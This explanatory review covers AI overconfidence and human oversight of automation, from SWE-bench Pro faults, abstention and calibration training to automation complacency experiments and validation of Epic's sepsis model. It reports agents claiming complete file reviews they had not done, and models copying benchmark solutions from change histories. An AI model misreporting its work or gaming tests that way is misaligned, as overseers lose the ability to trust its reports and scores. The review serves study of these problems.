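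OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4%, and a separate group of software engineers found 34.1%. If all the broken problems reject correct solutions, and a model solved every one of them, its true success rate would be 30 percentage points higher than its measured rate. The table also gives a middle case, which assumes that the model would do equally well on broken and sound problems if the tests were fair. In that case, GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate would be 50%, because it solved 35 of every 70 sound problems.

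| Model | Predicted after an ordinary review | Measured success | Middle case | Upper bound | Gap left at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 31% | 52% | 25 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 39% | 57% | 4 points |

The gaps shrink but remain. This is a rough bound, because the 100 problems Kaddour and colleagues sampled may contain a larger or smaller share of faulty ones than the whole benchmark. With a sample that small, chance could also shift a measured success rate by about 9 points either way, more than the remaining gaps for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude. Using the engineers' figure of 34.1% would remove Claude's gap.

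Other evidence suggests that the bound is generous. Some of the faults OpenAI counted let incomplete fixes pass, which inflates measured success. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole benchmark that found only 15–24% of the problems unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, which would also raise their scores.

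The faulty tests affect other findings too. At the upper bound, the estimates that GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude gave after searching for bugs would be too low. Faulty tests can also make a model look worse at telling good fixes from bad ones, because when a test wrongly rejects a good fix, a confident prediction of success is scored as an error.

Faulty tests are less of a problem for Barkan and colleagues' results. Their first two experiments used a different benchmark, which these audits did not cover. In the third, faulty tests could make a model look more overconfident, but they can't explain why its estimates rose as it worked, since the final success rate was the same for every estimate. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions from memory. This recall probably raised measured success, so the models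 could be more overconfident on unfamiliar problems.

### Later models and harder tasks

Overconfidence also appears in models released in 2026. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large model whose weights are public, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model read a task and estimated its chance of success before starting. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer terminal. The researchers measured success over up to 32 attempts per task, which gives a steadier figure than a single attempt.

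| Model | Overconfidence on TBLite | Overconfidence on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

All three models lowered their estimates on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell 2 to 3 points further. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. GLM-5.2 was less overconfident than the other two models, but it was the only large model in the comparison, so these results do not establish that its size is the reason.

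The small models were also worse at recognising success afterwards. Suvarna and colleagues showed each model 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task and asked it to pick the one most likely to have succeeded. Qwen3.5-9B picked a correct solution for 54% of tasks and GLM-5.2 for 65%, compared with 42% for random choice and 85% for a perfect judge.

An AUROC calculated across many tasks can mix an agent's ability to recognise a hard task with its ability to notice that a particular attempt is failing. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the two, using two small agents on simulated household tasks. In the first few steps, each agent's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.83 between different tasks, but between attempts at the same task it was 0.61 for one agent and 0.46 for the other. Over all steps, it was about 0.65 for both, but counting the steps in an attempt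 did better, at 0.75 and 0.68. An operator who wants to stop a failing attempt might therefore learn more from a step counter than from asking the agent.

Operators often rely on an agent's closing report instead of a predicted probability of success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which 12 models had to review every file in a set. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review or did not mention the gap, so about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. This measure compares the report with the files the agent opened, so it requires no judgement about intent. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. Experiments on human supervision address whether people rely on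 such reports.

### Declining to answer

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that lack a definite answer. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating her weight. A good response would ask for the weight or point out that it is missing. The researchers created other questions by deleting necessary information from mathematics and science problems.

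The researchers measured how often models abstained when they should have. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Larger models in the Llama family were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, although such training usually improves scores on answerable problems. These reasoning models sometimes invented the missing information, or expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

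This suggests that models have some of the information they need to abstain but do not use it when answering. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this, reporting that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. One possible cause is tests that reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe. Carefully written instructions made models abstain more often, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions can correct the underlying weakness.

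One part of the benchmark does involve a change in conditions, because it contains questions whose correct answers changed after the model's training data ended, a form of concept shift. On these questions, models that were more accurate overall tended to abstain less often when they should have. A more accurate model may therefore be more likely to give an outdated answer without warning. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

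### Dangers outside the assigned task

Asking a model for its confidence doesn't help if it answers the question correctly but leaves out something more important. Shin tested this with 64 invented radiology descriptions in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026). Each description included a lung nodule, which the instructions mentioned, and a dangerous finding the instructions didn't mention, such as air trapped around a lung.

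Four models received each description with three different instructions. The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings, the focused one asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one told the model to report only the nodule. The open instruction was a control for whether the model could recognise the dangerous finding at all. Shin counted an omission only if the same model had reported the finding from the same description under that instruction.

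With the open instruction, the models reported almost every dangerous finding. With the focused one, GPT-4o reported 8%, GPT-4o mini 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 53%. None reported any under the strict instruction, but that is little evidence about safety because the models were following the instruction. The results under the focused instruction are more worrying because it resembles an ordinary request and does not forbid mentioning other findings. The two OpenAI models completed the requested work-up in about nine out of ten cases, so a doctor reading the report would have little reason to suspect anything was missing.

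Shin then tested three more capable models on 24 of the descriptions. Under the narrower instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 still reported the dangerous finding in at least 83% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9%. GPT-5 never reported it, though only nine pairs of its responses were usable for the focused instruction.

A second model can catch many of these omissions. Shin asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check reports by GPT-4o mini against the original descriptions for critical omissions. GPT-4o mini had left out the dangerous finding in all 24 cases, and Claude caught every omission. On 24 descriptions without a dangerous finding, Claude raised three false alerts, a rate of 12.5%. If 1% of scans contained such a finding, that rate would produce about 124 false alerts for every 10 real ones.

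Shin, who wrote the study alone, generated the descriptions from templates and used two language models to judge the responses. The judges agreed closely, but Shin only spot-checked their decisions. A pilot with real chest X-rays showed similar omissions, but the judges disagreed too often for Shin to measure a rate. The experiment gives good evidence that a narrow instruction can suppress a warning, but only weak evidence of how often this happens in hospitals.

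### Training that rewards calibration

Developers may be able to reduce overconfidence through training. Reasoning models usually learn by trial and error, earning 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rewards guessing just as most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence q with each answer and subtracted a penalty for poor calibration:

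reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. A correct answer at 95% confidence earns 0.9975 points, and a wrong one at that confidence loses 0.9025.

If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where the reward is p². With p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 points on average and stating 95% earns about 0.24. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. The logarithmic penalty commonly used to train classifiers does not always reward that choice. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average, even with honest confidence, so the model could score higher by giving a deliberately wrong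 answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the degree of uncertainty would vary. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense.

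| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| The same, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

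The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions from HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, the error was less than half of what ordinary training produced, but seven times as large as on HotpotQA. Unlike the programming experiments, this one deliberately changed the kind of question between training and testing. Ovadia and colleagues similarly found that image classifiers' good calibration on familiar data did not last when the data changed.

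The model's ability to rank its answers declined much less, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and an average of 0.68 on the other datasets. Its confidence could still help an operator decide which answers to check first. But the operator would need to retest a rule such as "accept every answer above 80%" on labelled questions of the new kind.

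## Experiments with people supervising reliable automation

Operators often rely on a person to catch errors that a system's confidence does not reveal. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), arguing from studies of industrial plants and aircraft that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator may have become an inexperienced one. A failure also tends to call for unusual actions, which demand more skill than normal operation does. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half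 an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to a sudden failure doesn't have that time.

Watching for rare faults is also hard. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash had this job. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to write down readings does not guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

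She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training. She also suspects that early automated plants benefited from supervisors who had once run them by hand, experience that later supervisors would lack. She argues from scattered studies and does not measure how much worse people become at supervising a system they have found reliable.

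### The flight-simulation experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they described as the first experimental evidence of this effect. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults performed three tasks at once on a computer screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, switched pumps to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges.

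Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a gauge's pointer shifted away from its normal position. If the automation detected the shift, a red light came on and the system fixed the fault within four seconds. If it did not, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shift and press the right key. The groups differed in how many faults the automation missed.

| Group | Faults the automation detected, of 16 | Faults left to the participant |
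|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

The researchers told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also that they should focus on the other two tasks.

In the first block, the constant and variable groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, people with variable automation detected more of the faults the automation missed. Their detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

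Both groups had detected faults equally well in practice, when they watched the gauges without automation, so ability did not explain the difference. The variable group also did not do significantly worse at steering or managing fuel. In a second experiment in the 1993 article, watching the gauges was the only task, and people detected faults very efficiently whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable.

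### Competition for attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute such results to how people allocate attention. A busy person has to divide attention among tasks, and an automated task that has been going well seems to need little of it. The gauge experiments fit this account, because the effect disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the only task.

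Parasuraman and Manzey think automation bias depends on similar processes. Once the system gives an answer, people look less carefully at the evidence. They may then make errors of omission, such as overlooking an urgent letter that a classifier did not flag, or errors of commission, such as acting on a wrong recommendation.

According to their review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. They also conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. A second person is therefore not a reliable safeguard if both people start from the same automated advice.

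In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens summarises his 2013 analysis, with Onnasch, Manzey and Li, of earlier experiments. The more work the automation did, the more it tended to help people while it worked and the worse off it left them when it failed. Some people stop watching the process and miss the failure. Others notice it but no longer understand what the system is doing, so they intervene wrongly or too late.

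### When checking less is sensible

A person who divides their attention well between a system that rarely fails and their other tasks will still miss some of the system's failures, so missing one does not prove complacency.

Suppose a nurse needs three minutes to check a referral letter and catches 80% of the classifier's errors in the letters she checks. If the classifier gets 1% of letters wrong, she spends an average of 375 minutes for each error she catches. If catching an error is worth 200 minutes of her time to the health service, she is right to do something else. At an error rate of 5%, catching an error takes only 75 minutes, and she should go back to checking.

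The right amount of checking depends on the error rate, which a supervisor may be able to learn only by checking. Sensible trust includes regularly checking a small sample, and checking more when the stakes rise or conditions change. Complacency is checking less than the available evidence justifies. To demonstrate it, an experiment has to compare people's behaviour with some standard of good checking, because a count of missed failures cannot distinguish complacency from sensible trust.

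In the flight-simulation experiment, the low-reliability automation left people 3.5 times as many faults to find as the high-reliability automation, which should have given them good reason to watch the gauges more closely. Yet detection rates in the two constant-reliability subgroups did not differ significantly. The variable-reliability group's results also suggest that people in those subgroups could have watched more closely with little harm to their performance on the remaining tasks.

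The experiment divided 24 people among four subgroups, so it could have missed real differences. The stakes were also low, since an undetected fault ended by itself after ten seconds. Some participants may reasonably have taken the instruction to focus on other tasks literally, but that cannot explain the gap between the groups, because everyone received the same instruction.

### Doctors given faulty advice

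*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT. The trial took place in Pakistan from June to August 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the researchers recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy and gave them six fictitious cases to diagnose. Each physician could choose whether to consult suggestions from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received error-free suggestions and served as the comparison group. The others received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted the suggestions. The physicians who received flawed suggestions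 scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the comparison group.

So doctors who have taken a course on AI can still be misled by an AI's errors. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group without AI advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any benefit from right ones. The trial therefore cannot show whether doctors with a faulty assistant do worse than doctors with none.

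However, the average understates the effect on those who used the tool. If the 30% who did not consult it would have scored the same in either group, the difference among those who did was about 1.4 times the difference between the whole groups.

### Programmers supervising a coding agent

Someone supervising an AI agent has more to check than someone reviewing a single diagnosis, and the agent does much of its work without the supervisor. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. Some said they knowingly skipped checks on unimportant work, which may be sensible. One said they checked a system's work at first, then handed tasks over once it seemed to be doing well. Others realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention, one of them when an AI tool cited an article that did not exist.

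The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function directly into the participant's file. The participant could read, edit or run the function, or question the agent, and could submit the function only after it passed a set of automatic checks. In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task, failed the checks in another, and in the third contained a defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

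Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these misses came from simple neglect. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, but the defect made it ignore refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

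| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code.

Skill mattered as well as attention. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Some participants also left the checking to the agent, asking it to handle unusual cases or write the tests. This is risky because an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

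A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the code had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects both before and after the visible failure.

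A manager would learn little about whether people are still checking properly by asking how confident they are, because participants were about as confident on tasks where they missed a silent defect as on tasks where they fixed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 out of 5 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed, though mainly when compared with the same person's usual rating. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time presumably went into repairing it. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the two outcomes.

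Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of supervision will get worse with use. Agents produce plans, commands and reports faster than people can read them, and keep asking for permission, so people start approving requests without reading them. Supervisors also get less of the practice they need to judge the work, because the agent does it for them. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may then train agents on feedback from people who no longer supervise well, and the next system would learn from their mistakes.

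This position paper adds a feedback loop to Bainbridge's argument. It draws on studies of other kinds of automation and on users' own accounts, and does not measure how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills. The argument is weakest where people stay skilled in other ways, such as by still doing much of the same work themselves.

### Two declines at once

An invented example shows why it matters if people check less while conditions are changing. Suppose a system processes 10,000 cases a month and gets 1% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of these errors and miss 20 a month. After a long reliable period, they catch only 40%. A distribution shift then raises the system's error rate to 5%, and the reviewers miss 300 errors a month.

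| Per 10,000 cases | Before | More errors, reviewers still alert | More errors, reviewers less alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Caught | 80 | 400 | 200 |
| Missed | 20 | 100 | 300 |
| Missed, as a share of all cases | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |

Missed errors rise fifteenfold because the system makes five times as many errors and the reviewers miss three times the share of them, 60% instead of 20%.

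The count of caught errors makes the problem look much milder. It rises from 80 to 200, and a manager who assumes that reviewers still catch 80% would infer an error rate of 2.5%, half the true rate. In a worse case, the system's error rate doubles to 2% while the catch rate halves to 40%. The reviewers still catch 80 errors a month, but missed errors rise from 20 to 120.

The example assumes that the reviewers do not respond to the extra errors. In practice, catching more errors might make them more careful. The coding experiment offers limited support for this, since participants did better on silent defects right after a visible failure. But errors nobody notices cannot have this effect.

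### Remedies and their costs

Varying the automation's reliability reduced complacency in the flight simulation, but it also made the automation less reliable. On average, the variable automation detected 72% of faults. If people caught 80% of the rest, the two together would catch about 94%. Automation that detects 87.5% of faults would match this if people caught 55% of what it missed. Automation that detects 99% does better even if its supervisor catches nothing. Deliberately making a very reliable system less reliable is therefore hard to justify, unless its reliability is likely to collapse. Parasuraman and colleagues were concerned about such a collapse, and suggest that complacency could limit performance when even automation that had been 99% reliable fails completely.

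Bainbridge rejected the related idea of making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

An organisation can instead plant known errors in the reviewers' queue and remove them before anyone acts on them, which leaves the system unchanged. In the invented example, reviewers who received 50 planted errors a month would catch about 40 when alert and about 20 after their decline. This drop would reveal the decline, which the count of real errors caught does not show. Reviewing the planted cases would take two and a half hours a month at three minutes each. However, people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so a good result is weak evidence of how reviewers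 would handle kinds nobody anticipated.

The coding experiment resembles a trial that plants errors and gives participants feedback. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checks about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. All participants received feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the gain. Their confidence predicted whether they had found the defect no better than before.

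Another remedy is to show people more about what the system is doing, such as its confidence, its reasons or the data it used. Wickens counts 15 studies of such measures. Twelve found that the measures reduced the harm from automation failures, and none found that they increased it. He still advises keeping displays simple so they do not distract users or add to their workload.

Showing people a model's confidence can mislead them under distribution shift. The referral classifier would display 95% for every rural letter, so a nurse who relied on that figure would have less reason to check the letters that needed extra checking. Displaying the original letter beside the classification would avoid this, but she would have to spend time reading it.

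Training can help if people experience failures instead of just hearing about them. Wickens recommends letting trainees encounter a failure in training so that their first one doesn't happen during real use. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training does not prevent automation bias, which is compatible with training reducing it. Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wants simulator training to teach general problem-solving strategies.

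An organisation can also automate less, for example by having a system summarise the evidence without recommending a decision. Wickens notes that this makes failures less harmful but also gives up some of the benefit when the system works. Where failures are rare and easy to repair, the lost benefit may outweigh the reduction in harm.

### Short experiments and months of work

The flight-simulation participants supervised the automation for two hours in total. The programmers completed six tasks, and the physicians read six cases. Experiments this short can establish causes because researchers control the system's errors and assign people to conditions at random. They are less informative about how much people will check a system after a year of using it at work.

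Failures were far more common in these experiments than they would be in a good deployed system. Even the more reliable automation in the flight simulation missed a fault every five minutes on average, and two thirds of the agent's programs began with a defect. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the 216 tasks in the coding experiment would probably have contained no failures, and researchers would need about 71,000 tasks to observe 71 failures. Wickens points out that when failures are this rare, a user may not encounter one before the one that matters. People who see errors every few minutes have more reason to stay alert, so the experiments probably understate complacency in this respect.

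Other differences, such as an artificial task and an unfamiliar system, could instead make people look more careless than they are at work. One programmer said that the tasks felt unimportant and did not deserve much effort. A doctor with a real patient has stronger reasons to check advice, and may learn over months which kinds tend to be wrong.

Two hours is also too short for an experienced person's skills to fade, so these experiments don't test the part of Bainbridge's argument about lost practice. Testing it requires following people who already work with automation, as researchers have done by studying endoscopists' skills and the logs of people who use AI agents.

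## Field studies of systems in use

Field studies examine systems that people already depend on. Conditions change for reasons no experimenter chose, and mistakes harm patients or customers, so staff have good reason to check the system's output. But researchers have much less control than in a laboratory, and can rarely compare a hospital with an identical one that never installed the system. The correct answers may be missing, or may depend on what staff did after reading the output. Researchers can also study only the systems whose owners give them access, so many failures are never published.

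### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early antibiotics and fluids can save lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that warns staff which patients are at risk. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

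Epic's sepsis prediction model computes a weighted sum of variables from a patient's record and converts it into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates several times an hour. Each hospital chooses an alert threshold, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8. When a score reaches the threshold, a nurse or doctor receives an alert and decides whether to examine and treat the patient. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, nobody had independently validated the model when researchers at the University of Michigan decided to test it.

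*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with outcomes for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 of the stays (7%) involved sepsis. The researchers measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported one between 0.76 and 0.83.

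At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and caught 843. Alerts on a random 18% of stays would have caught about 460. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

An alert helps most when doctors would otherwise treat a patient late. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive timely antibiotics. It missed 1,709 other patients with sepsis, of whom 60% received timely antibiotics and about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of the patients whom doctors were slow to treat, and staff would have had to evaluate 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

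### Predicting what doctors already suspected

Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things, so distribution shift may not fully explain the sepsis model's lower AUROC at a new hospital. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

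In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much the model's measured performance depends on which of its scores are counted. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital from 2018 to 2020 and varied only that choice.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
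| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital can therefore look excellent or no better than chance. Part of the fall occurs simply because the record contains less information early in a stay. To check this, the researchers built a comparison model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell between the second and third conditions, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than that of Epic's model.

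So the Michigan result is weaker evidence of distribution shift than it first appears. Much of the failure may lie in the stated objective, which rewarded predictions that matched what doctors had already done. Comparisons between hospitals are better evidence that the setting matters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the pooled AUROC at 0.65 and finds that results varied between hospitals far more than chance would explain. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals. The model did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

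Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to assess many patients, and had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

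The choice of threshold affects the number of false alarms, but it can't explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. A threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range, and a hospital committee at Michigan had chosen it for real alerts. A higher threshold would have missed at least as many sepsis cases. The objection about tuning is stronger, since an untuned model may perform worse than a tuned one. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Survival matters more than AUROC, but this association doesn't establish that the alerts caused the improvement.

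### Alerts during the first COVID-19 wave

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis model's alerts because nurses had reported too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' reports against alert data in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

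| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts to 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts, and the number of alerts kept growing, to 1,504 a day two weeks later.

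The researchers did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite the large difference in alerts. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC, which measures ranking, could therefore have missed the problem its nurses complained about.

This failure was easy to notice because it produced too many alerts, whereas the Pennsylvania algorithm produced too few prompts.

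### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. The second version also remained fairly accurate when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, a test the original had failed.

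To compare the sites, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for catching 60% | Flagged encounters with sepsis | Alerts to evaluate per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
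| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital cannot safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and staff would have had no warning that alerts were missing. Without a blood count, the model also gives no reliable score in the first hour, so the researchers at Michigan had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases.

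Using a model can also distort the labels needed to judge it. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which could turn a false alarm into a recorded case and make the model look more accurate. The distortion was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals installed the new version. However, the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

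Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, avoided this problem by running the new model without showing its scores to staff. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a version not adjusted to local patients on 31,951 stays there. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used one score per stay, as most evaluations do, but 0.62 when they checked every hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. With the hourly check, there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one.

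One reason for the gap is that the usual method uses a sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarm. Another is that half the patients without sepsis left within five hours, which gave them little time to trigger a false alarm. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare staff, but muting them for eight hours lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alarm could suppress a later correct one.

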